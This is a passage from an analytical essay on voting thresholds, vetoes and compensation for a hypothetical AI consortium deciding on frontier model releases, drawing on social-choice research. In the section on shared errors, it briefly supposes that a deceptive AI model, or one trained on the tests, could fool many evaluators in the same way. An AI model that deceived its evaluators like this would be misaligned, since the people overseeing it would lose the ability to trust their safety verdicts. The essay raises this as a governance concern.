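A real board would also talk before voting and could do something other than approve or refuse. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the jury model and identifies general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity avoids errors better than any other rule. Mistrials help because a vote to convict can now matter both when all the others want to convict and when they all want to acquit, so a juror can no longer assume that the rest of the evidence points to guilt. An AI board could get a similar effect by ordering more tests after a split vote instead of treating the split as a refusal.

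Discussion should help most when members really do want the same thing. If all nine put their evidence on the table and agree on κ, they will reach the same conclusion, and any threshold from one to nine gives the same result. But the research does not agree on which rule best encourages people to share evidence. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, cite several studies in which unanimity discourages it, and Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. In Bouton and colleagues' own model, however, members can share everything under unanimity, because anyone who would lose from the proposal in all circumstances can simply block it and has no need to lie. Under majority rule, such a member would invent a warning to win over the others. (They recommend majority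 rule combined with a veto for each member.)

When voters' interests are opposed, pooling their evidence may be impossible. Deng and colleagues study voters of two types who want opposite outcomes once the facts are known, and who can coordinate with others of their type. Under mild technical assumptions, if the two types are nearly equal in number, no voting mechanism reliably produces the outcome the larger type would choose with full information. In an AI consortium, this problem could arise if a large bloc would profit from a release even when the model is dangerous for the other members, because the bloc would have a strong incentive to report that the tests looked fine.

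### When members make the same mistake

Nine board members who read the same evaluation report are unlikely to make independent errors. If the evaluators failed to draw out a dangerous ability, all nine will probably miss it.

Even a small amount of shared error can make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that in one case out of ten all the members adopt the conclusion of a single report, which is right 70 percent of the time, and in the other nine they judge independently as before. The board then approves at least 3 percent of unsafe models at any threshold, because the report is wrong in 30 percent of the cases where everyone follows it. Nine yes votes are now only about 3.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, down from 2,050 times when the members always judged independently. Eight yes votes and one no are still 377 times as likely for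 a safe model, because a no vote means the members did not all copy the report.

At κ = 10 the best threshold is still six. At κ = 100 any threshold does worse than refusing every model, although eight votes would have been enough if they were independent. Approving 3 percent of unsafe models is three times as bad as refusing all the safe ones, and raising the threshold cannot reduce that 3 percent. The board would need different evidence, such as a second evaluation by people using other methods.

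Li and Hai model shared errors more generally. Each voter's judgement has a part that is common to all voters and a part of its own, and the correlation between voters is 0 if there is no common part and approaches 1 as the common part takes over. With positive correlation, adding voters no longer drives the error of a majority to zero. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, the error of an infinitely large majority is

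Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For voters who are right 70 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 25 percent. A single voter is wrong 30 percent of the time, so an unlimited number of voters removes only a sixth of the error.

In their model, unanimity can also be weaker evidence than a near-unanimous vote. This happens when errors are more closely correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. In one of their examples with nine voters, eight approvals are better evidence of quality than nine, because a unanimous yes suggests that something has misled everyone. A deceptive AI model, or one trained on the tests, might create this pattern because it would fool many testers in the same way.

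To measure the correlations, Li and Hai had 28 language models act as reviewers. They ran 20 open-weight models themselves and reached the other 8, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, through online services. The models checked 400 factual claims, 400 solutions to mathematics problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct verdict on every item was known. Each model voted on each item four times, which gave 174,384 votes. Li and Hai estimated accuracy and correlation from half the items, used these estimates to choose thresholds for committees of three to nine voters, and tested the thresholds on the other half.

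Asking the same model repeatedly was almost useless because the median correlation between its answers was 1.00. Open-weight models from different families still had average correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Predicted losses explained 97 percent of the variation between rules and committees when the predictions accounted for correlation, compared with 84 percent when they assumed errors were independent.

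The effect on decisions was smaller. Li and Hai score each rule by its rate of wrong refusals plus κ times its rate of wrong approvals, multiplied by 100. Simple majority scored 60.25. Choosing the threshold to suit κ, while still assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50, and also allowing for correlation reduced it further to 50.77. So about four fifths of the improvement came from choosing the threshold to suit κ, even though allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases.

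These proportions probably understate how much shared errors matter for a frontier release. The study used values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and a rare error shared by all the voters has little effect in that range. With κ at 100 or 1,000, the same error could dominate the result, as it does in the single-report example.

The general lesson applies to human boards, because the mathematics is the same for people and machines, but the measured correlations do not. The language models gave one-word answers, with extended reasoning turned off, to questions much simpler than whether a frontier model is safe. Human members with different expertise may catch different flaws in the same report, which would lower the correlation. They may also defer to the most confident expert, which would raise it. Nobody can yet calculate the correlation for decisions about frontier models the way Li and Hai did, since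 that requires many past decisions whose correct answer is known.

Their results give a board reason to doubt that variety among its advisers is enough. After adjusting for ability and type of task, they found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families. Likewise, two evaluation firms with different owners may make the same mistakes if they run the same tests. A board with nine members and one report should treat its evidence as closer to one piece than nine, even if the lab has withheld nothing from that report.

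### When any one member can act alone

If each of nine labs could release a similar dangerous model, one lab's decision would be enough for a release, so the labs would in effect be using a threshold of one, even if they had never agreed to it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone is well-meaning. The person who acts is the one with the highest estimate of the benefits, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. They compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

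In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of an action plus an independent random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each agent has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the action for a good one. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents and 79 percent with nine.

Unanimity has the opposite fault. When any member can block an action, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate, so nine members would block an equally *good* action 79 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, but accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement. A simple majority effectively follows the middle estimate. With nine members whose errors are independent,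 it would make the wrong decision less than 1 percent of the time, whether the action was good or bad.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to remove the bias. The simplest way is to share evidence first. This may not settle the disagreement, though, and it can be harmful when the evidence is dangerous, as a detailed account of a model's ability to design weapons might be.

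A second approach is for each agent to adjust its own estimate by assuming, before it acts, that everyone else has looked at the question and decided against acting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors reason the same way when they imagine that all the others want to convict. If true values vary as widely as the errors do, each of two agents should act only when its estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four agents only when it is more than 1 standard deviation above. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do these calculations in practice.

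The remaining approach changes who decides, without changing what anyone believes. Agents can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote and respect the result, or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would agree. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though that person could still be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February. An AI consortium with a binding vote would be a similar remedy, but a lab outside it with a comparable model could still act alone.

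The main objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They concede that history does not clearly favor their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias toward it may have been useful. This answer is reasonable, but it requires someone to judge, field by field, whether there is currently too much independent action or too little.

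Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing will check for dangers. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think are worthless, since society benefits from the few that work. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. This suggests treating AI model releases differently depending on how easily a lab can correct a mistake. Being able to withdraw a faulty service within hours is a safeguard somewhat like later drug testing, but a lab doesn't have that safeguard if it publishes the model's weights.

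A group that decides to vote must also decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to those who could carry out the action. They are fairly easy to identify, but this rule could exclude others who never developed the ability only because they thought the action was a bad idea. If only labs with frontier models could vote on whether to release them, anyone who had judged such models too dangerous to build would have no vote.

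## Unanimity, vetoes and minority protection

A seven-vote threshold still lets seven members impose a loss of 30 on each of the other two, and only unanimity rules this out. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) note that many international organisations could not exist without giving members some kind of veto.

### The argument for unanimity

Bouton and colleagues trace the argument to the economist Knut Wicksell, writing in 1896, and to Buchanan and Tullock. It has three premises:

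1. Each member can tell whether a proposal would leave it worse off than the status quo.
2. Members vote no if they would be worse off, and otherwise vote yes.
3. The status quo is an acceptable outcome when members cannot agree.

If the first two premises are true, a proposal that wins every vote harms no member, so nobody has to weigh one member's gain against another's loss. The third premise matters because requiring unanimity does not help members whom the status quo already harms.

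Hold-outs violate the second premise. Suppose all nine members would gain 10 from a release. One of them could refuse to vote yes until the other eight paid it a total of 40, and each of the eight would still gain 5 by agreeing. If two members tried this, the remaining seven would have to pay 80 out of a total gain of 70, and the release would fail even though everyone wanted it. Under a seven-vote rule, the seven could go ahead without them. Critics of unanimous juries similarly complain about the obstinate juror who forces a retrial.

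Unanimity can also take a long time. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* argues that unanimity can produce good decisions if a split jury can try again without penalty, but Bouton and colleagues point out that the members may have to vote on the same proposal many times. If nine members are each right 70 percent of the time and vote honestly, they all agree in only 4 percent of votes. They are almost certainly right when they do, but reaching agreement takes about 25 rounds on average, even if each round brings new and independent evidence. A board deciding on a frontier model could rarely wait that long.

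The first premise fails when members misjudge their own interests. If a release would benefit all nine members, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would lose, the chance that at least one blocks the release is 37 percent. With a threshold of seven, blocking takes three mistaken members, and the chance falls below 1 percent. Unanimity makes it rarer for a release that would harm a member to be approved, but a member that underestimates its exposure can still vote for one.

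The third premise is the hardest to defend for AI. Suppose a model is already on the market, and three members each lose 30 from it while the other six each gain 10. If withdrawing it takes all nine votes, any of the six can keep it running, so unanimity protects the members who are causing the harm. Bouton and colleagues accept that a unanimous rule cannot treat the two outcomes equally if it must always produce a decision. They restrict their analysis to groups with a well-defined status quo that should change only by agreement, and exclude cases such as elections, where equal treatment of the options is essential. A consortium could make approvals expire, so that keeping a model on the market also took nine votes, but then any member with a trivial complaint could end a useful service.

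Groups often grant vetoes for reasons that have little to do with this argument. In 1945 the great powers made clear that they would not accept a United Nations Charter without a veto. The Security Council also needed their troops and money to enforce its resolutions, so a resolution they opposed might have had no effect. A state that supplied most of an AI consortium's chips could demand a veto for both reasons, whether or not unanimity was the best rule for the group.

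### Majority rule with a veto

Under unanimity, a member cannot report evidence against a proposal without also blocking it. Bouton and colleagues separate reporting from blocking by letting each member vote yes, vote no or veto. A proposal passes if at least *k* members vote yes and nobody vetoes. In their main version *k* is a simple majority, so a board of nine would need five yes votes and no vetoes.

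Their simplest example, restated here for a model release, has three members. The model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each member has one piece of private evidence, which is right two times out of three. Some members want the release only if the model is safe, and consider releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one equally bad. Others would lose from the release even if the model is safe, perhaps because the model would take over their market. Each member knows which of these groups they belong to, but not which group the others belong to.

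A member who would lose in either case vetoes the release, and it fails. Unanimity gives the same protection. Under majority rule, the other two members could outvote that member.

If all three members want a safe model released, they should release a model when at least two of their three pieces of evidence are reassuring. Under majority rule with a veto, members with reassuring evidence vote yes and members with a warning vote no, which leads to this decision. A member with a warning has no reason to veto, because the veto would change the result only if the other two both voted yes, and then their evidence outweighs the warning. The group is right about 74 percent of the time, which is the best it can do with this evidence and the same as under majority rule without a veto. Under unanimity, strategic voting reduces this to 65 percent.

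The possibility of a self-interested veto does not change how the other members vote. If someone vetoes, the release fails however the others vote, so they can vote as if everyone shared their goal.

The rule can even use evidence better than majority rule does. Suppose a test gives a warning for 30 percent of dangerous models but only 1 percent of safe ones. A warning is then 30 times as likely if the model is dangerous. A clean result is only 1.4 times as likely if the model is safe, and eight clean results together are about 16 times as likely. One member's warning therefore outweighs clean results from the other eight, and that member should veto. Attempts to get a model to carry out a cyberattack may produce evidence like this, because a successful attempt proves much more than a failed one. Under majority rule, a member whose attempt succeeded would have only one vote out of nine.

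Bouton and colleagues prove that when members share a goal, the rule never does worse than majority rule, because members can vote as they would under majority rule and the best available way of voting is always an equilibrium. A later version of their paper also proves that some value of *k* makes the best use of the evidence, however reliable that evidence is. For nine members who are each right 70 percent of the time, with κ at 10, the consortium would require six yes votes and no vetoes.

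### Where the rule could fail

The proofs assume that members receive independent evidence and cannot pool it before they vote. If equally cautious members could pool it, they would decide just as well under unanimity. Members may also differ in how cautious they are. For three members with two levels of caution, Bouton and colleagues prove that their rule beats unanimity in some cases, and a computer search over a fine grid of the remaining cases found no exception. The rule also has a second equilibrium, which they consider unstable, where nobody casts an ordinary no and the rule works exactly like unanimity.

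A more serious problem for an AI consortium is that their voting model assumes no member would want to release a dangerous AI model. Suppose four of the nine members would profit from the release even if the model were dangerous, and always vote yes. The release then needs only one more yes vote, and the other five may have to veto on weak evidence to stop it, which is the same problem that unanimity has. Raising *k* would help if the consortium knew how many members would always vote yes.

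The rule also does not prevent hold-outs or vetoes over small losses. If eight members gain 10 each and the ninth loses 1, the ninth can veto a release that would leave the group 79 better off. One possible remedy is to limit how many vetoes each member can use. Another, which Bouton and colleagues suggest, is to let a proposal pass if a majority votes yes and no more than a fixed number of members object strongly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this would protect larger minorities and still make good use of the evidence.

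In the nine-member example, a release should fail if it draws more than two strong objections. Three members who would each lose 30 could then block it, as they can under a seven-vote rule, but three members who only had doubts could vote an ordinary no without blocking it. The board could therefore use one threshold to protect members who stand to lose and another to judge the evidence, all in a single vote. It would have to trust members to keep strong objections for real losses.

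The UN Security Council already uses a version of majority rule with a veto. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it or abstain. The UN Charter seems to treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, but the Council stopped reading it that way early on. Between 1946 and 1997, it adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions without all five permanent members voting in favor. In December 1973 it passed one on which all five abstained. Bouton and colleagues cite observers who thought that allowing abstentions let the Council act more effectively, but such accounts cannot show whether its decisions were better.

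### Testing the rule in the laboratory

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested the rule on 864 people at the University of Bonn. A computer picked a red or a blue jar, and each member of a group of nine privately saw one ball drawn from it. The group then voted on which jar it was, with red as the status quo, and everyone earned more if the group was right. In one setting, 70 percent of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the other, 30 percent of the balls in the red jar were red, compared with 1 percent in the blue jar, so a red ball was as decisive as the cyberattack evidence above. Each session had 50 rounds, and the table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25.

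| Rule | Evidence right 70% of the time | One warning is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| The same rule with different labels | 36.3% | 15.7% |

Majority rule and unanimity each did badly in one setting, while majority rule with a veto did fairly well in both, although the difference between the veto rule and unanimity in the second setting was not statistically significant. In the first setting, almost all the extra mistakes under unanimity were failures to choose blue, which correspond to refusing a safe model.

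The last row shows how much the wording of the ballot matters. People could still support blue, oppose it mildly or block it, but the blocking vote was labelled "red" and the mild vote against was labelled "abstain". In the first setting, 28 percent of the people who saw a red ball blocked blue, up from 2 percent, and most of the rule's advantage disappeared. Bouton and colleagues doubt that experienced voters, such as Security Council members, would make this mistake. An AI board could avoid the risk by calling the ordinary vote against a release "no" and the blocking vote "veto".

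Everyone in the experiment wanted the same thing, so nobody had a reason to veto out of self-interest or hold out for a better deal. The experiment therefore tested how well groups used evidence but did not test minority protection.

Vetoes can also reveal private information. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) studied a system for organisations that apply the same published rule, such as a voltage limit for spacecraft parts, but keep their own test records private. In a pilot, each organisation could veto a change to the rule if its records showed a problem. A veto protected an organisation only in the cases it had records for. An organisation could also estimate another's private limit by making repeated proposals and observing its votes. After nine attempts, one estimate was 37, when the true limit was 38.

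O'Hare's final design has no voting. A neutral body checks each change, partly against reference data that no participant chose, although O'Hare knows of no application where such data exist yet. In an AI consortium, vetoes could also reveal a member's private information. If a member vetoed every model above a certain level of hacking skill, the others could estimate how good that member's defences were.

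### Blocking power in proportion to numbers

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose protections between majority rule and a veto for everyone. Each voter ranks a list of options and marks the ones they find acceptable, and the group can consent to any number of them. A later process chooses among the options the group consented to, so each one has to be defensible by itself. The paper gives three reasons for the group to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

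A threshold deals with the first reason. For the second, they adapt the proportional veto, which Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. It lets a united group with a third of the votes block up to a third of the options, the ones it likes least. A group of *s* out of *n* voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. With ten options and nine voters, three voters can block an unacceptable option if they all prefer at least seven others, so if they agree on the three worst options and find them unacceptable, they can block all three. Moulin showed that giving groups any more power than this can result in every option being blocked.

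The proportional veto ignores how popular an option is with everyone else. Dong and colleagues therefore also define an approval-weighted veto, which divides *s* by the number of voters who accept the option instead of by *n*. If six of the nine voters accept an option, the other three have blocking power of 3/6 and can rule out their four worst of ten options. If only five accept it, the same three have blocking power of 3/5 and can rule out five. The table shows the largest share of options that a united group can block when everyone else accepts all of them.

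| Objectors out of nine | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22% | 29% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 44% | 80% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% |

A small group has about the same power under both rules, but under the approval-weighted veto a majority can block anything it finds unacceptable.

For the third reason, Dong and colleagues add a step that compares the options in pairs. If everyone accepts at least one option, this step removes every option that someone rejects.

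They tested the rules on five datasets. The table counts the cases in which a simple majority test let through at least one option that a minority could block under the proportional veto. It also counts the cases in which the proportional veto let through at least one option that fewer than half the voters accepted.

| Dataset | Majority test fails a minority | Proportional veto passes an unpopular option |
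|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical questions (319 cases) | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated elections (600) | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections (9) | 0 | 9 |
| Priorities for kidney transplants (60) | 37 | 60 |
| Policies for self-driving cars (60) | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted veto never had either problem, but this follows from its definition, so the experiments are more useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail. They also show that the extra protection need not cause gridlock, since the approval-weighted veto let through roughly as many options as the majority test did. Without the pairwise step, though, it often kept options that some people rejected even when everyone accepted another option. This happened in 132 of the 175 sets of AI answers that included one everyone accepted.

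These rules protect minorities much less when the vote is simply whether to release a model. With only two options, opponents of release prefer exactly half of the options to it. Under the proportional veto they then need five members to block it, which is majority rule. Under the approval-weighted veto they need four, so a release would pass with six votes, and the six winners in the nine-member example could still impose losses of 30 on the other three. To protect minorities better, a consortium would have to vote on a longer list of options, such as internal use, access for vetted customers, a public service with various safeguards, and release of the weights.

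Whoever writes that list has a lot of power. If five of ten options were slight variations on a release that harmed the same three members, those members could use the proportional veto to block three of the variations, but the other two would remain available. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are truthful, but a member could gain blocking power by falsely marking options as unacceptable.

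### Finding a mix that everyone accepts

Adding options can also make unanimity easier to reach. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder accepts them. Each stakeholder scores the options in its own way and has its own minimum score, such as the score it gives the system already in use. A deployment can mix the options, for instance by sending 90 percent of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10 percent to a safer one. In one of their examples, three stakeholders cannot agree on any single option but all accept a mix of 25 percent option A, 60 percent option B and 15 percent option C.

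| Stakeholder | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Sometimes no mix satisfies every stakeholder, such as when one needs at least 60 percent of A and another needs at least 60 percent of B. The developer then has to come up with a better option, such as a version with more safeguards.

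Choo and colleagues give algorithms that either find an acceptable mix or prove that none exists, using only yes-or-no answers about proposed mixes. Stakeholders never have to reveal their scores directly, and the algorithms don't compare scores between stakeholders. They learn a stakeholder's exact requirements only when that stakeholder rejects the current proposal. In the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. If no mix satisfies everyone, finding the one that satisfies the most stakeholders is computationally hard in general, even with full knowledge of their scores.

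The method assumes that stakeholders care only about their average score across the mix. This assumption is reasonable for harms that add up over many uses, such as bad advice or lost sales, but poor for misuse, because an attacker can try again. If 90 percent of requests go to the riskier model, someone who sends two requests has a 99 percent chance of reaching it at least once. A lab also cannot get a quarter of the risk by publishing 25 percent of a model's weights. It could hold a lottery with a 25 percent chance of publishing them, but a member that accepted those odds would have no protection if it lost.

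Stakeholders also have to answer honestly. One that would accept a score of 0.6 could claim to need 0.7 in the hope of getting a better mix, and if several did so, the algorithm would wrongly report that no acceptable mix existed.

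## Compensation when the losses are known

Suppose seven of the nine members would gain a total of 70 from a release and the other two would lose a total of 60. Suppose also that everyone can see who would lose and how much, and that members can make binding promises to pay. If making the payments costs nothing, the winners can give the losers 60, keep 10, and win all nine votes.

The original release, with six winners and three losers, would still fail because the winners cannot afford full compensation. With free payments, unanimity therefore passes every release that benefits the group and blocks every release that harms it, and no member ends up worse off. (This leaves aside hold-outs, who might demand most of the remaining 10.)

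### When payments are costly

Let *d* be the deadweight cost per unit the losers receive. To compensate the losers fully, the winners must spend 60 × (1 + *d*). They gain 70, so they can afford this only if *d* is at most one sixth. At *d* = 0.2 they would need 72, so unanimity would block a release that would have left the group 10 better off.

In *Incomplete Social Contracts*, Aghion and Bolton (2003) ask which voting rule people would choose behind a veil of ignorance if compensation has a deadweight cost. They show that, quite generally, some form of majority voting is better than unanimity. A lower threshold reduces payments because the winners only have to compensate the losers whose votes they need, but it gives the other losers less protection.

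| Votes needed | Losers the winners must pay | Amount those losers must receive | Highest *d* at which the release passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Both | 60 | 1/6 |
| 8 | One | 30 | 4/3 |
| 7 | Neither | 0 | No limit |

At *d* = 0.1, the release leaves the group 4 better off under unanimity, after the winners spend 66 on compensation, and 10 better off under a seven-vote rule. A member who might be on either side can expect to gain about 0.4 under unanimity and 1.1 under the seven-vote rule. A cautious member might still choose unanimity, because under that rule the member would never lose 30.

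The result counts against requiring unanimity, but it does not favor a simple majority, because five votes would also pass a release with five winners and four losers that would leave the group worse off by 70.

Winners may also be unable to raise the money. Harstad writes in *Organizing Cooperation* (2003) that Aghion and Bolton assume people's limited wealth makes some projects impossible to finance if every loser has to be compensated. This could easily happen with AI, where much of the gain may be scientific, military or far in the future. If each of the seven winners gains 10 but can raise only 5 in cash, their combined 35 is enough to pay one loser but not both, even at no deadweight cost.

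### Does compensation lower the right threshold?

Compensation only moves value from winners to losers, so it cannot turn a release that harms the group as a whole into one that benefits it. Compensating losers is therefore not enough reason for a consortium to lower its voting threshold.

Suppose the rules require winners to pay each loser an amount *c*. Each loser's loss falls by *c*, and the winners' bill for that loser is *c* plus a deadweight cost of *dc*. The group as a whole is worse off by *dc* for each loser. Adding this to Aidt and Giovannoni's formula, the release benefits the group when the share of members who gain from it, before any payments, is at least

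(*y* + *dc*) / (*w* + *y* + *dc*)

This is slightly higher than the threshold without compensation. With *w* = 10, *y* = 30 and full compensation of 30, it changes as follows:

| Deadweight cost per unit received | Share of members who must gain | Members out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 7 |
| 10% | 76.7% | 7 |
| 20% | 78.3% | 8 |
| 50% | 81.8% | 8 |

Compensation can change how members vote. A member who loses 30 from the release and receives 15 is still down 15 and votes no, so the number of yes votes still shows how many members gain. A member who receives the full 30 breaks even and has no reason to block the release.

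Compensation also changes how the winners vote. If six members gain and three lose, full compensation costs each winner at least 15, which is more than the 10 it gains, so the winners vote the release down. If seven gain and two lose, each winner pays about 8.6 plus the deadweight cost and still votes yes if *d* is below one sixth.

A high threshold therefore blocks fewer good releases when compensation is cheap, and the winners bear the losses they cause. But requiring compensation can do harm when it is expensive. At *d* = 0.2, paying the two losers wastes 12, more than the 10 the group would gain from the release.

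### Promises in exchange for votes

Members can also arrange compensation themselves by promising something in exchange for votes. Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, model a committee voting on a reform that benefits the group overall. Before the vote, members can promise each other payments that depend on the result. These can be money, favors or future actions. In an AI consortium, they might be computing time or support in a later vote.

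Suppose a release needs eight votes. The seven winners might try to save money by paying 31 to only one of the two losers, who would come out 1 ahead. The other loser would still lose 30, so it could offer the first one 2 to refuse the deal, leaving both better off than under the deal. The table above applies only if losers cannot make such counter-offers. If they can, the winners have to compensate both losers in full, which matches Lazrak and Zhang's result for reforms that would fail without payments.

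Losers can get compensation even when the winners already have enough votes. Under a seven-vote rule, the two losers can block the decision if one winner changes sides, and they would pay up to 60 for that vote. In Lazrak and Zhang's model, the winners prevent this by promising to compensate the losers. For the nine members, the cheapest stable arrangement has each winner paying the losers about 8.3, or 58.3 in total. This leaves the losers 1.7 short of full compensation and each winner with a gain of 1.7, so the losers cannot afford to buy a vote. Under a simple majority, the losers would need three winners to change sides, and they would receive 52.5. Lowering the threshold from nine votes to five therefore costs the two losers only 7.5 in total.

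Harstad similarly finds that when payments cost nothing to make, the threshold has no effect on which projects pass, and gives examples from the European Union. Britain could have vetoed the Single European Act but accepted compensation instead. France could not formally block a reform of farm policy during the Uruguay Round of trade talks, but the reform failed anyway.

The threshold still affects who pays. In the original example, the three losers could stop the harmful release under a simple majority by paying two of the winners slightly more than 10 each. They would pay much less than the 90 they would otherwise lose, but they would be paying for their own protection. Members might also propose harmful releases in order to be paid to drop them. Under a seven-vote rule, the three could block the release without paying anyone.

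Lazrak and Zhang's result also depends on four favorable conditions: everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain or lose, any group can coordinate, promises are enforceable, and nobody withdraws a promise without the recipient's consent. They show that without the last condition there may be no stable outcome.

Members outside a deal can do much worse when they cannot make counter-offers. *Minority Voting and Public Project Provision* (Gersbach, 2007) models a simple majority vote on a package that one member proposes, including who pays for it. On a board of nine, the proposer needs only four allies and charges the other four members as much as the rules allow. The proposer can do this even when there is no useful project to pay for. If the rules let the board charge each member up to 8 and *d* is 0.25, the four outsiders lose 32, the proposer gets 25.6, and the other 6.4 is wasted.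 An AI consortium that allows side payments should therefore limit what a majority can take from the members it outvotes.

### Paying members who lose the vote

The rules could instead guarantee compensation to members who vote no and lose. *Freezeout, Compensation Rules and Voting Equilibria* (At, Béal and Morand, 2013) models a bidder who wants to buy a group of owners' assets and needs a certain number of them to accept. If enough do, the others must sell too, at a price set by a court. The model covers buyouts of minority shareholders, land purchases and debt restructuring.

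In one example, a bidder needs seven of ten owners to accept. Each asset is worth 1 to its owner, and all ten together are worth 15 to the bidder, so selling all ten creates a gain of 5.

| Court's price for owners who refuse | Chance that each owner accepts | Expected total gain | Bidder's share | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 76% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
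| 1.5 | 70% | 3.25 | 0.94 | 2.31 |

When the court's price is generous, each owner would rather refuse and let the others accept, and the sale fails if too many refuse. Raising the price from 1.4 to 1.5 makes even the owners worse off.

A higher threshold doesn't always help the owners either. In another example, requiring seven acceptances instead of six cuts the owners' expected gain from 9.54 to 8.86 and raises the bidder's from about 8.35 to 8.64. Under the higher threshold, each owner is more likely to be decisive, which makes them more willing to accept.

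At and colleagues also consider paying the same price to owners who refuse as to those who accept. The sale then always goes through, but the bidder offers only 1 and keeps the whole gain.

An AI consortium differs from this model because its members have different losses and keep their assets. But the incentive to refuse would be similar if a member received 40 for voting no and 30 for voting yes. The consortium could avoid this by basing each member's compensation on its loss, however it voted. The two losers would get a total of 60, and the winners would keep the remaining 10, less any deadweight cost. If the consortium wanted the losers to share the gain, it could pay them slightly more than they lose.

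### Letting the losers decide who pays

Gersbach proposes a system called minority voting. The group first decides by simple majority whether to go ahead with a project. If it approves, only the members who voted no can vote on how to finance it, and in the main version they all have to agree. A cap limits how much any member has to pay.

Suppose the cap is 9 and the release has seven winners and two losers. Five winners vote yes, just enough to pass it. The other two winners vote no to keep their say over the payments. The four no voters can then charge all seven winners 9 each. This raises 63, which covers the losers' 60 if *d* is at most 5 percent.

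Choosing the cap is difficult. With a cap of 8, the seven winners would pay only 56, so the losers would reject any plan. With a cap of 11, no winner would vote yes, because it might have to pay more than it gained.

Minority voting with this unanimity requirement passes only projects that leave nobody worse off. It also prevents members from using the vote simply to take money from a minority. But members may never propose some useful projects, because too few members would gain more than the highest possible payment. Gersbach finds that simple majority does better only when it passes a useful project that would not go ahead under minority voting, and the waste from redistribution is less than the project is worth.

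For an AI consortium, the strongest feature of this approach is that the members threatened by a release would control the compensation. But if members approve a release and then fail to agree on payments, the status quo remains, so a single no voter could still block it by holding out.

### Preparing for a release

A member can often reduce its losses in advance. For example, it could repair weaknesses in its power grid before the release of an AI model with strong hacking skills. Harstad models how the threshold affects such preparation. Members choose a threshold, then invest privately in getting more out of a future project, and finally vote on the project.

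After the investments, the members who gain most from the project form a coalition just large enough to pass it. They divide the surplus equally among themselves and take as much as they can from everyone else, leaving each outvoted member only just willing to accept the result rather than break the rules.

In this model, nobody invests under unanimity. A member that gains more from the project has to pay more to those that gain less, so it bears the cost of preparing while the others get the benefit. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Under a low threshold, members invest too much, because a small coalition has fewer losers to compensate and more outsiders to exploit, so everyone wants to be in it.

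The two effects balance when the threshold is

(*v* + *r*) / *µ*

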